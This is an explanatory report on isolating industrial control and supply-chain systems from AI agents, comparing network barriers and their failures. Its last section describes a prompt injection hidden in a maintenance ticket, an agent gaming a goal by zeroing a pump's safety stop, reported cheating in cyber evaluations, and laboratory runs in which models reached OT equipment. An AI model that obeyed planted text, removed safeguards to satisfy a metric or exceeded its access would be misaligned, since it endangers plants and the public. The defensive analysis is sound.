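# Which Industrial Control and Supply-Chain Assets to Keep Air-Gapped from AI Agents, and What Isolation Costs

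## Control systems, AI agents and what an air gap between them means

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, circuit breakers, valves and cranes. A fault in office IT, which handles documents, payments and messages, can be expensive, but a fault in OT can also flood a street or injure someone. Companies in power, water, chemicals, transport and logistics have begun to connect AI to their OT, and some of that AI can take actions as well as give advice. Operators therefore have to decide what an AI agent may read and command on each machine. The strictest option is an air gap, which means that an asset has no wired or wireless connection to less trusted networks.

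### One reading's path through a water works

A small, fictional water works adds chlorine to its water before the water leaves for the town. A sensor on the outlet pipe measures 0.6 milligrams of chlorine per litre. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer in a cabinet near the pipe, compares that reading with its setpoint, or target value, which is currently 0.8. The reading is too low, so the PLC speeds up the dosing pump without anyone intervening, then repeats the comparison a fraction of a second later.

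The same reading also goes up to the control room, where an operator sees it on a screen and can type in a different setpoint. The historian, the plant's data archive, stores it with a time stamp. A copy goes to the office network, where one employee puts it into the monthly water-quality report and another uses the dosing totals to order more chlorine.

Engineers usually describe this arrangement with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels 0 to 5 by its distance from the physical process. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, still call it a widely accepted framework in the guidance on AI in OT they wrote with seven partner agencies.

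| Purdue level | At the water works | AI use that CISA and ASD's ACSC list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | Source of training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screen and the supervisory (SCADA) software behind it | Early warning of equipment faults |
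| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Reporting, purchasing, billing | Language models and AI agents for office workflows, analysis of plant data |

The level numbers describe what each device does, but they don't separate the devices. A cable from the office switch to the PLC would work, and both devices would keep their level numbers. The operator has to add any barrier between levels, such as a firewall. Commands travel down through the same levels that readings travel up, so a number typed at level 2 becomes a pump speed at level 0.

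The agencies' table omits two pieces of equipment that are important here. One is the safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate set of sensors, logic and valves whose only task is to bring a process to a safe state. The water works receives its chlorine as pressurised gas, so the storage room has its own gas detector, logic unit and valve, which closes the supply if gas leaks. These parts resemble level 0 and level 1 equipment, and a drawing would show them at those levels, but they belong outside the control chain because the valve has to close even when the PLC has failed or is doing the wrong thing.

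The other is the engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to write and load programs for controllers and safety systems. Drawings tend to put it at level 2 or 3, which understates its importance. Whoever controls the workstation can rewrite the dosing program and, if the same machine also serves the gas shut-off, the safeguard too. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports a finding by the security company Dragos that in 2025 several state-aligned groups began identifying engineering workstations and copying configuration and alarm files to learn how a process behaves before interfering with it.

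### What counts as an AI agent

Plants have used automated decision-making for decades, so the term "AI agent" needs a clear definition. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly define agents as software that uses AI models to process data, make decisions and start autonomous actions, and they include systems without a language model.

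Fixed control logic is older and simpler than an AI agent. An engineer wrote the rule that links the chlorine reading to the pump speed, another engineer can read it, and the same inputs and stored values always give the same output. The agencies count this logic as AI in the broadest sense, along with one class of safety instrumented systems, but they aim their guidance at machine learning, language models and agents.

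A predictive model learns a pattern from data and outputs a number or a warning. The agencies give the example of a model that detects likely failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. A similar model at the water works could use vibration data from the historian to estimate when the dosing pump's bearing will wear out, and a person would then decide whether to order a replacement.

An agent given the same data might notice that chlorine runs low whenever demand peaks, look up how operators handled earlier peaks, raise the setpoint through a software tool and order more chlorine, all without an engineer having written that sequence in advance. An agent built on a language model might choose a different sequence the next time, because developers usually build some randomness into the model's outputs.

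The categories overlap. A predictive model whose output goes straight into a controller also acts on the plant, though it has far fewer actions available than an agent. When deciding which connections to allow, a system's label matters less than which assets it can reach. An agent can reach an asset if some chain of connections, however long or unplanned, lets its output change the asset's state without a person carrying it.

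### Five levels of access

Between an air gap and full control there are several intermediate arrangements. The chlorine system can illustrate all of them.

| Access level | What passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | Nothing in either direction | The gas shut-off in the storage room has no link to any network where an agent runs |
| Data out only | Copies of plant data | An agent in the office reads dosing data and drafts the monthly report |
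| Advice carried out by a person | Data out; a person brings the answer back | The agent recommends a setpoint of 0.9, and the operator decides whether to type it in |
| Checked commands | Data out; values in, within fixed limits | The agent sends a setpoint, and a separate filter rejects anything outside 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Free commands | Data out; any command in | The agent writes any setpoint it chooses, or loads a new program into the PLC |

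"Data out only" and "advice" can use the same link. A data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, can feed a copy of the historian in the office, and the agent reads that copy in both cases. Under "advice", the operator also reads the agent's recommendations and carries out the ones they accept at the control console. Inspecting the cabling alone would not show which arrangement a plant uses. A plant that already exports data one way can therefore start taking advice from an agent without a new connection. The operator's judgement is then the main check on a bad recommendation.

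With checked commands, fixed rules do that work, and they have to sit outside the agent, where its errors cannot alter them. *AI has ended the assumption* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises a 2026 survey report in which Michael Hoffman, an instructor at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, recommends several such rules. He says the system between the AI and the controller should reject values beyond the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change and flag anything outside the normal operating range. He also recommends that a person sign off safety-related changes. The cap on speed matters because a change to an acceptable setpoint can still trip the plant if it happens faster than the process can absorb.

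### Two readings of "air-gapped from AI agents"

A plant manager who describes a controller as air-gapped from AI agents may mean either that the company has put no agent of its own there or that no agent, whoever runs it, has a network path to the controller. The company can achieve the first with a purchasing decision, but someone has to trace the network's connections to establish the second.

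If no AI agent has a path to a controller, then no agent is on the controller's own network. But an agent can have a path to the controller without being on that network. Suppose the water works has bought no AI for its control room, but its purchasing department uses an agent to handle orders. That agent has an account on a file server, which exchanges data with the historian. Years ago, an engineer gave the historian permission to write values into the SCADA software because it saved time during testing. Each link was made for a sensible reason, but together they give the purchasing agent a path to the dosing pump.

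Outsiders' agents need even less help where control equipment is directly reachable from the internet. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, identified 19.6 million distinct OT devices and services on the public internet in 2024, more than four times the 2023 figure, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026). Several of the most common products in that count manage heating and ventilation in buildings. The number of internet addresses rose by only 42% over the same year, so part of the increase may come from finding more services on each address. The upward trend is less doubtful. Geller (2026) reported in October, in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, that disclosures and hacking campaigns had hardly reduced the amount of important infrastructure online.

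More than 70% of attacks on OT begin in office IT rather than through direct exposure, according to figures reported by Help Net Security. An executive at Palo Alto Networks blames "the persistent assumption of isolation" for security plans that begin only at the plant floor. Attackers already use AI, regardless of a utility's own policy on buying it. In one intrusion that Dragos reported in May 2026, a commercial AI tool identified a water-sector management interface as a route toward OT, though Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) notes no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

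A plant with an ordinary air gap can also have an AI agent inside it. If the water works installed an agent on a server in the plant, with no outside connection, the plant would still be air-gapped from the internet and from its own offices. But the agent would have whatever access to the PLC the local network allowed.

### Two kinds of supply-chain asset

"Supply chain" has two meanings in this field, and both name things an operator may want to keep away from agents.

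In the everyday sense, supply-chain assets are systems for moving goods, such as warehouse software, port cranes, freight scheduling and automatic ordering. The water works depends on a chemical supplier's order system and the schedule of the tanker that delivers the chlorine. Some of these assets, such as cranes and conveyor belts, are OT. Others are ordinary business software, whose errors have physical effects only indirectly, for example when a lorry fails to arrive.

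Security engineers more often use "supply chain" to mean the systems that provide software, updates and remote support to control equipment. For the water works, these include the PLC manufacturer's update server, the contractor's remote-maintenance connection and the laptop that a visiting technician plugs in. A fault or intrusion in one of these systems reaches the controller, and possibly the controllers of every other customer of the same vendor.

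Attackers have been using this route more. Help Net Security reports that 30% of respondents in Hoffman's survey named supply-chain compromise as an entry point, up from 21% a year earlier. The share naming compromised removable media rose from 15% to 24%. That category includes the engineering laptops and vendor-supplied drives that carry patches into air-gapped plants. Dragos observed a group it calls KAMACITE targeting the European OT supply chain in late 2024 and early 2025. According to Help Net Security, the group sent deceptive emails to engineers and vendor staff and held long conversations using industry terminology. KAMACITE has historically prepared access for the group tied to the Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016.

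Cutting the vendor off altogether is rarely practical. In a separate survey, covered in Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), SANS asked 696 practitioners what would happen if their main automation vendor disappeared tomorrow. Ten percent said they could operate indefinitely, and 58% said they would be down within a year. The question covered every form of dependence on the vendor, so the answers don't show how much of that dependence requires a live connection.

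### How far AI already connects to control systems

Hoffman's survey provides the most direct evidence because it covered whether AI can send anything back to the equipment. Of the responding organisations, 37% had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Help Net Security reports that where AI was already in operational use, 26% of deployments could send values or instructions to the control equipment, usually through the cloud. Another 26% of answers were "unsure", so at most 48% could rule out a write path.

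Those percentages cover only some of the responding organisations. If all of the 37% counted as operational deployments, just under 10% of responding organisations (0.37 × 0.26) would have AI with write access, and fewer would if pilots fall outside the base. The survey also covers AI in general, including predictive models that trim a furnace temperature, so the 37% is not the share of plants that run agents.

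It is also unclear whom the figures represent. SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), which announces what appears to be the same survey, names the security vendor OPSWAT as sponsor. Neither the announcement nor Help Net Security gives the number of respondents or explains how SANS recruited them, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. (The 696 practitioners belong to the other SANS survey.) The write-back figure is best read as evidence that an appreciable number of such connections exist, and its second digit is not meaningful.

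Other surveys report very different levels of AI use, mostly because they measure different things. Cisco, which sells industrial networking equipment, surveyed more than 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries, and 61% said they were actively deploying AI at scale, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* (2026). Palo Alto Networks surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders and found that only 19% used AI across four or more operational areas, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026). The figures are lower still for AI agents. In a vendor-sponsored survey reported in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 5.0% had agentic AI in production for OT security and 16.2% had it in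 a pilot. Those figures cover security work such as sorting alerts and don't measure how many companies use agents to control equipment such as pumps.

Engineers' descriptions are consistent with the lower numbers. Krans and Idzikowski, who work at an automation firm, write in *Agentic AI in OT* (2026) that today's agents mostly monitor equipment and flag anomalies. An agent might notice that a machine's failures correlate more with its operating cycles than with calendar time and suggest a new maintenance schedule, and an operator then decides whether to adopt it. Krans and Idzikowski expect that agents will have to perform well in simulated copies of a plant before anyone gives them control of narrow, well-understood processes. Some companies are moving sooner. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), chief executive Robert Lee describes early deployments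 and serious discussions of agents that make decisions in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee gives no counts, and Dragos sells monitoring for these sites, but the company can also observe many of them directly.

The "unsure" answers may be the most useful result in the SANS survey. Usually one company supplies the AI, another hosts it in the cloud and a third makes the control equipment. According to the SANS report, none of them documents whether the whole arrangement can send commands. Staff also add their own connections. Krans and Idzikowski report that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on the plant floor, often without company rules on how those tools may interact with critical systems. In the survey that Nozomi Networks co-sponsored, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems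 or continuity of operation.

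## How each kind of network separation works and how it fails

AI agents and most intruders act through software, so a barrier that someone can remove by changing a setting protects a controller much less than one that a person can remove only by connecting a cable. The barriers below are listed from weakest to strongest. The fictional water works could put any of them between its offices and its dosing PLC.

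### Virtual networks and access lists

A virtual local area network (VLAN) makes one physical switch behave like several. The switch labels each message with its group's number and delivers it only to ports in that group, so the water works could keep office computers and the PLC apart without buying a second switch. Access lists are rules in switches and routers that permit or refuse traffic by address, port and protocol. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with agencies from six other countries, makes such filters the minimum between network zones.

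CI Fortify, a guide to isolating critical systems that CISA and ASD's ACSC issued in July 2026, rates these administrative controls as "minimally effective" and accepts them only as an interim measure. They are weak because the same equipment carries both kinds of traffic and only its configuration keeps them apart. Anyone with administrator rights on the switch can change that configuration. If the IT department gave an agent those rights to manage the network, one mistaken command could connect the office network to the plant's. The guide gives a similar warning about software-defined networking, in which a central program configures many devices at once.

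VLANs offer little protection once an attacker controls the device that enforces them, as attacks on at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms showed in December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published the next month by Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, describes the attacks. Each affected farm used one device as both its firewall and its gateway for remote access. The gateway was reachable from the internet and accepted a password without a second factor. Many of the farms had VLANs, but the intruders had administrator rights on the device and probably used them to obtain a login valid for every VLAN. They could have gained the same access without that login by changing the device's configuration. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity.

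### Firewalls and buffer networks

A firewall sits between two networks and blocks whatever its rules don't allow. A stateful firewall also tracks open connections, so it can let a reply through without a separate rule. Deep packet inspection reads the content of each message, so the firewall can allow commands that read a value and block commands that change it. At the water works, this would stop the historian from writing to the SCADA software, even though an engineer once gave it permission. The firewall has to decrypt encrypted messages to inspect them, so a compromised firewall could expose everything it inspects.

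The NCSC recommends a buffer network, usually called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between plant and office. The water works would keep a copy of its historian there for office staff and their agents to query. An intruder who took over the copy would still have to cross another boundary to reach the plant.

A firewall is a computer, so this arrangement can be undone through software alone. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, note that a flaw in a firewall's software could let an attacker rewrite its rules, and that AI is speeding up the discovery of such flaws. A careless rule can also undo the arrangement without an attacker. Even a sound firewall passes everything its rules permit, including a bad setpoint from an agent that has permission to send setpoints.

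### Connections opened only from inside

Vendors and remote engineers often need access that a buffer network alone doesn't provide. The NCSC advises that the plant initiate every connection outward. The outside party connects to a broker in the DMZ, which relays the session. The plant has no port waiting for incoming connections, so an internet scan finds nothing to attack. Staff can enable the connection for one job and disable it afterwards.

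An outbound connection is one started from inside the plant's network, but most connections carry data both ways once they are open. If a gateway at the plant connects to a vendor's cloud service, an agent in that service can send commands back through the same session.

Intruders also exploit outgoing connections. At a large Polish heat and power plant hit on the same day as the wind farms, CERT Polska found traces of a tool that opens a tunnel from an internal workstation to the attacker's server. Limiting outgoing connections to a short list of permitted destinations might have stopped it, but a rule against incoming connections would not have, because the tunnel starts inside the network.

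The intermediary is another weak point. The same intruders entered the plant's remote-access portal through accounts without a second authentication factor. They then used saved shortcuts, some with stored passwords, to get to jump hosts, the intermediate computers staff use to reach other systems.

Remote access is a common way into industrial networks, although the survey evidence is thin. Half of the incidents in SANS's 2025 survey began with unauthorised external access, often through a contractor's maintenance link, according to Channel Post MEA's *21.5% of Organizations Experienced an ICS/OT Cyber Incident in Past Year*. Fewer than 15% of organisations had advanced controls on remote access. SANS Institute's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025) drew on 330 respondents, so if all of them answered the question, half of the 21.5% that had an incident is roughly 35 organisations.

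### Data diodes

A data diode physically limits data to one direction, whereas a firewall relies on rules. An ordinary fibre-optic link has a transmitter and a receiver at each end, so it can carry light both ways. In a diode that sends plant data to the office, no fibre carries light back, so a stolen password or a software fault on the office side can't open a return path through the diode.

Story and den Besten built a data diode for about $70 from two off-the-shelf network converters and a fibre splitter, and covered the receiving converter's transmit port with electrical tape. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. The $70 version still needs special software, because most network programs rely on replies, which a diode blocks.

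TCP, the usual protocol for reliable transfer, depends on those replies. The sender requests a connection, the receiver confirms, and the sender confirms in turn before any data moves. The receiver then acknowledges what arrives, and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. A diode blocks the receiver's first confirmation, so the connection never opens. One-way links use a simpler protocol, UDP, which sends packets without waiting for a reply. If a packet is lost, the receiver cannot request it again and the sender cannot detect the loss.

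Many control protocols run over TCP, so plants need a way to make it work. Chan and Zhou (2021), in *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid*, describe the usual solution, a proxy server on each side that imitates the missing partner. For the water works it would go as follows:

1. The plant historian opens a normal TCP connection to the first proxy, which completes the handshake and acknowledges the data.
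2. Software repackages the data for the one-way link and adds error-correcting information, from which the far side can rebuild some lost packets.
3. The packets cross the diode.
4. A second proxy opens a new TCP connection to the office historian and delivers the data. Any reply from the office historian stops there.

The acknowledgement in the first step means only that the plant's own proxy has received the data. If packets are lost on the way across, the plant historian still records a successful delivery.

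Badly configured diodes can also disturb the plant. The guide from CISA and ASD's ACSC gives the example of a diode that drops handshakes. A device that never receives the reply it expects may keep retrying or report a fault.

Story and den Besten measured how often one-way transfers fail by sending 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) 10,000 times with each program and setting. Netcat, a basic tool with no error correction, delivered 93.89% of the transfers intact. UDPcast without error correction delivered between 77% and 83%. Lidi delivered 99.29% with its default of 2% extra repair data, and no transfer failed with 50% extra.

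In Story and den Besten's tests with a minimal program they wrote, 99.99% of the lost packets had crossed the fibre and reached the receiving computer, but the program collected them too slowly and its buffer overflowed. Sending more slowly didn't always help. When the receiving program handled reading and writing in a single thread, 33% of transfers succeeded at 500 megabits per second, against 99.6% at full speed. Losses also came in clusters, so a duplicate sent immediately after the original can be lost with it. Their finished program, pydiode, sends blocks of 100 packets twice and adds a checksum so the receiver can detect an incomplete file.

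These tests used mini PCs and Macs, and vendors publish no comparable figures for industrial products. Even so, an agent that reads plant data through a diode needs sequence numbers or checksums. Without them, it can't tell an hour of lost alarms from an hour with no alarms.

### When a diode is a design mistake

A diode ensures that data flows in only one direction, but it doesn't check what the data contains. The NCSC's fifth principle, on hardening the boundary of an OT network, recommends outbound-only flows wherever possible. The simplest way to do this is to use a one-way protocol with suitable network rules. Owners of high-threat or high-risk sites may want to enforce the direction in hardware, because a configuration error cannot then reopen the return path.

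The NCSC also considers diodes useful for bringing hard-to-inspect data into an isolated network, such as logs and network traffic recordings sent to a separate security-monitoring system. A malicious file hidden in the logs might still infect that system, but it could not send anything back through the diode. In an emergency, a plant can keep an outbound diode running after cutting its other links, so people outside can still see its readings.

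The design mistake, which the NCSC calls an "anti-pattern", is to install two diodes, one in each direction, with software on the trusted side that processes incoming content and coordinates the two flows. Each diode still passes data only one way, but together they make a loop. An office agent at the water works would receive chlorine readings through one diode and return setpoints through the other. An attacker could then send a malformed message that exploits a flaw in the plant software that reads it, and receive stolen data along with the readings. Chan and Zhou objected similarly to earlier proposals for adding a reverse channel, because they thought it highly uncertain that such a diode would keep its advantage over a firewall.

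For traffic in both directions, the NCSC points to cross-domain solutions, which are sets of controls designed for one specific data flow, with hardware protection at the key boundaries. The NCSC's minimum condition is that hardware verifies the structure of untrusted content before software on the trusted side parses it. For the chlorine setpoint, the hardware might accept only a fixed-length message containing a single number. This makes the plant's software harder to attack, but a correctly formatted setpoint can still be wrong. An operator who wants checked commands at this level of protection therefore needs both the structural check and fixed limits on the value.

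### Physical separation and isolation

Under the CI Fortify guide, two networks are physically separate only if they share no active equipment, such as switches, routers, repeaters or servers. They may share a fibre-optic cable if each has its own strands or its own wavelength. Backup generators and uninterruptible power supplies that support the plant must also be unreachable from less critical networks.

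Isolation is the ability to disconnect and keep operating. CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish it from separation because a plant with separate equipment can't necessarily work alone. Suppose a waterworks has its own switches and cables, but control-room logins depend on a directory server in the office. If the operator cuts the link between the networks, no one can log in. The agencies' guide lists other services that plants often get from the office, including backups, digital certificates, clock signals and the system that translates computer names into addresses. It recommends periodic tests that isolate all vital systems, since testing only some may miss a dependency.

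Physically separate networks may still be connected through a firewall or diode, which then determines what traffic passes between them. Software cannot create a path where no equipment joins the networks, but it can use any link the operator left in place.

A utility with sites spread across a region may be unable to separate its network completely because the sites communicate over a telephone company's physical lines. In that case, the guide calls for strong encryption from dedicated devices and for operators to treat the carrier's network as potentially hostile.

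### How air gaps fail

Full disconnection removes the last network link, so data, patches and an agent's advice cross only when a person carries them. Researchers have demonstrated unusual ways of signalling across the gap, but the security company ESET (2021) found no actual or suspected use of them in real attacks.

ESET reviewed all 17 malware toolkits then known to target air-gapped networks and found that every one used USB drives to move data in or out. Many exploited flaws for which a patch already existed, according to Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems*. Air-gapped plants are vulnerable to such attacks because updates reach them late. The CI Fortify guide warns that even the machine an operator uses to scan incoming drives may miss updates during a long isolation.

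The best-known attack of this kind is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that infected PLCs at an Iranian nuclear facility and damaged centrifuges (Chan and Zhou). Investigators found evidence that someone had physically planted it, according to the Center for Internet Security's *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying*.

More recent attacks have used the same route. A group called GoldenJackal stole data from air-gapped European government systems at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. Help Net Security reports that the share of SANS survey respondents naming removable media as an entry point rose to 24%, yet security for removable media and portable devices fell from fourth to seventh among budget priorities in the same year.

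The rise doesn't establish a trend. SANS's 2022 survey put removable media at 37%, according to Security Magazine, so the figure has moved a long way in both directions. OPSWAT, which sponsored the 2026 survey, sells protection for such devices. The numbers do support treating removable media as a common route.

An engineer's laptop can do more damage than a removable drive because it runs its own programs. The engineer might use it on a hotel network one day and plug it into a PLC the next. If the laptop runs an AI agent with permission to execute commands, the agent can reach the PLC while the laptop is connected to it, even though the plant's network diagram still shows an air gap.

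Radio links are also easy to miss. The NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link inside a plant may not appear on any diagram, and that purchased equipment can contain undocumented devices. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) describes an attack through a mobile link that the owners had reason to consider private.

The intruders began at a wind farm, where a mobile router connected the farm's controller to the grid operator. The farm used a serial connection for that traffic, as the operator required. But nobody had set rules for the router's management port, and someone had connected that port to the farm's own network. The intruders used the port to enter the operator's private mobile network, where any device could contact any other. On that network they found a heat and power plant's controller that still had its default administrator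 password and was also connected to the plant's control network.

The attackers explored that network for a week and then stopped the steam turbine and the water treatment system. The plant supplied heat to about 50,000 residents, but staff restored it quickly enough that none of them lost heat or electricity. The staff initially blamed contractors working on site. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack by this route but found that the same permissive configuration is common in Poland. It advises plants to trust a private mobile network no more than the internet if they can't verify how its operator has configured it.

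Shared servers and leftover connections break the separation less noticeably. A backup server with one network card on the office network and another on the plant network connects the two, even if every switch is separate. A modem that a contractor installs for a weekend of testing does the same until someone removes it. The CI Fortify guide recommends repeatedly trying to reach each network from the other, with an alert if an attempt succeeds. An operator who relies on an air gap has to keep checking for such links, because any new one ends the isolation.

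### Are air gaps a myth?

Sivesind (2026), in *OT/ICS Report*, writes that the air gap and the complexity of industrial equipment used to provide "a thin layer of security by obscurity" and that Dragos's latest annual report shows that this era is over. This is true of many supposedly air-gapped plants, which have maintenance links, shared servers or radio connections that attackers find.

Obscurity stops protecting equipment once an attacker learns how it works, but an air gap still keeps that attacker from connecting to it. A plant breached through a forgotten modem had no air gap at the time, so the breach is poor evidence about plants that maintain one.

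A maintained gap prevents live control from outside. At the Polish heat plant, the intruders scanned for devices, tried passwords, returned days later to try again and then opened the SCADA interface, probably to check the result. Each step required a working connection. Malware that crosses a gap on a USB drive has to carry its instructions with it and can get new ones only from another drive. A gap would also prevent an outside AI agent from trying something, observing the effect and adjusting.

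GoldenJackal's thefts show that slow exchanges can be enough for espionage. Sabotage of a particular process is harder to prepare without feedback, though Stuxnet shows it can be done. ESET's count of 17 toolkits suggests that few attackers make the effort, but it includes only discovered toolkits. In ESET's announcement of the study, researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas says that a full air gap gives extra protection but "is not a silver bullet".

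Partial separation also helps. In a commentary on Dragos's report, the SANS Institute writes that the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" where plants had a defensible network structure. That is a qualitative judgement from an organisation that sells security training, but it fits the Polish case, where the intruders failed to log in to the heat plant's firewall on two days. Those attempts left records that investigators later used.

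| Barrier | What passes | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| VLANs and access lists | Whatever the settings allow, in both directions | Administrator rights on the switch or router; a configuration error |
| Firewall with a DMZ | Permitted traffic in both directions | A flaw in the firewall's software; a loose rule; harmful content in permitted traffic |
| Brokered connection opened from inside | A two-way session while it is open | A stolen login to the broker; malware inside that opens its own tunnel |
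| Outbound data diode | Data out, with possible losses | A second link around the diode; a return channel that someone adds later |
| Cross-domain solution | Content with an approved structure, in both directions | Harmful content in the correct format; plant software that parses content before hardware has checked it |
| Physical separation | Whatever the remaining link carries | A weakness in that link; an overlooked device connected to both networks |
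| Full disconnection (air gap) | Whatever people carry in or out | An infected drive or laptop; a forgotten radio, modem or shared server |

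## What can go wrong when an AI agent reaches a control system

An AI agent with a path to a control system can cause damage in three ways. The operator's own agent can make a mistake, someone can manipulate that agent through the text or data it reads, or an outside agent can get in. A defence against one may not stop the others.

### Three ways to ruin the same pump

The fictional water works has a pump that lifts treated water from a ground-level tank to the town's water tower. The tank holds 120 cubic metres, and the filters refill it at 40 cubic metres an hour. The pump normally removes water at the same rate, but at full speed it removes 100 cubic metres an hour. If the tank empties while the pump is running, the shaft seal loses the water that cools and lubricates it and can burn out within minutes. To prevent this, the PLC stops the pump when the level sensor reads 10%. The company's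 AI agent can set the pump's speed and change the 10% threshold.

Suppose the level sensor sticks at 70%, or 84 cubic metres. The water level stays the same at first because inflow and outflow are equal. Then electricity becomes cheap for a few hours, and the agent runs the pump at full speed because the sensor still shows a fairly full tank. The tank loses 60 cubic metres an hour and is empty after 84 minutes. The PLC doesn't stop the pump because it relies on the same stuck sensor. A float switch wired directly to the pump's motor would have stopped it, since it depends on neither the sensor nor the PLC.

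The agent can also misjudge the tank when the sensor works. Its forecast may assume that the filters run as fast as they did in winter, although algae slow them in summer. Engineers use the term drift when conditions change and a model no longer fits them. The PLC's 10% stop would still protect the pump, but the agent could remove that protection if it misreads a goal. For example, if a manager wants the agent to slow the pump but asks only for fewer low-level shutdowns, the agent can comply by changing the stop level from 10% to zero.

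Someone who wants to wreck the pump may not need to log in to the PLC if the agent reads maintenance tickets. They could add a sentence to a ticket telling the agent to set the stop level to zero. A language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, so it may treat the sentence as an order.

False readings can mislead an agent without any text. In attacks on US government, water and energy sites since March 2026, intruders manipulated the data on operators' screens, according to FBI findings reported in Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*. An agent that took its data from the same system would have received the same false numbers. Even if such an attack leaves the equipment undamaged, a manufacturer that can't trust its temperature or inspection records may be unable to ship a batch, as Eurasia Review's *The Factory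 Is Still Running* points out.

An outside agent has to take more steps. It has to reach the PLC, find out which stored value is the stop level, replace it with a harmful one, and keep that value in place until the tank is empty. Staff may notice before then.

### Few measurements of operators' own agents

The tests that laboratories published in 2026 mostly concern outside agents, and for an operator's own agent there are mainly warnings. The consulting firm Booz Allen lists hallucinations, faulty reasoning and drift among the risks of agents that act across systems, and adds that deceptive prompts can misdirect an agent even when it stays within its authorised permissions. When the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, joined CISA and ASD's ACSC in releasing their guidance, it also warned that AI brings new safety and security risks to OT. Neither warning includes the error rate a plant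 manager would want, such as how often an agent sends a harmful value in a thousand hours of ordinary operation.

The nearest evidence comes from hacking tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent cheats when it satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task as intended. An agent at a pump station would be doing the same if it changed the stop level to reduce the number of shutdowns. The finding shows that the problem exists, but hacking tests reward unusual solutions, so it doesn't show how common cheating would be at a pump station.

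Better figures may come from Stormbreaker, a testbed the US Department of Energy released in July for evaluating language models and agents in power systems and other operational technology (*CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026).

### Booz Allen's laboratory tests

On 6 October 2026, Booz Allen published a study of what AI models can do once they have a foothold near an industrial network. The company's isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, imitates a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of IT and OT devices in separate office, intermediate and production zones. The PLCs, motor drive, sensors and robotic arm are real. According to Infocom, a Greek technology publication, staff told the models the boundaries of each subnetwork and gave them general directions, but no source code or engineering documents.

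The models met the objective in all eight scenarios. In one run, they went from a breached perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Townsend (2026) also reports this figure in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. In another scenario, they found the robotic arm and moved it within minutes.

In one scenario, a SCADA gateway already had logged-in connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the models had identified. A SCADA gateway is a server that passes data and commands between the control room and the equipment. If an agent can reach such a gateway, an operator should therefore add everything the gateway controls to the list of assets the agent can reach. According to the model's output, someone with access to the gateway could also send commands to the controllers and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. Eurasia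 Review notes that the model did not deceive a real control room.

Help Net Security reports that the models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done. They saved time by combining research, planning and troubleshooting that had previously required days of work by several specialists.

A person approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect, so the study shows what the models could do with a cooperative supervisor. The 16 minutes is therefore a poor estimate of how long an unsupervised attack would take, and it comes from a single run. "Eight out of eight" is not a success rate, because it doesn't include how many attempts each objective took.

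Booz Allen calls its results preliminary, and no one has independently replicated the tests. The firm chose the objectives, built the plant and did not name the two models. It also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells OT security services. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 completed OT security assessments.

Infocom reports that firewalls, network segmentation and security software on individual computers delayed some actions and prevented others. One controller at first rejected a command to stop. In one run, a local control setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. Motors often have a selector that blocks network commands, for instance during repairs. A physical selector switch gives more assurance than a software setting because an agent can't turn it.

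In other cases the models changed their method or found another route. They were harder to detect when they used the equipment's own protocols and connections that other devices already trusted. Booz Allen recommends tightening segmentation, reducing remote access, eliminating default and reused passwords, and monitoring controllers for changes. It also advises plants to keep tested backups of controller programs and settings and to practise restoring them.

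### From one command to a harmful process

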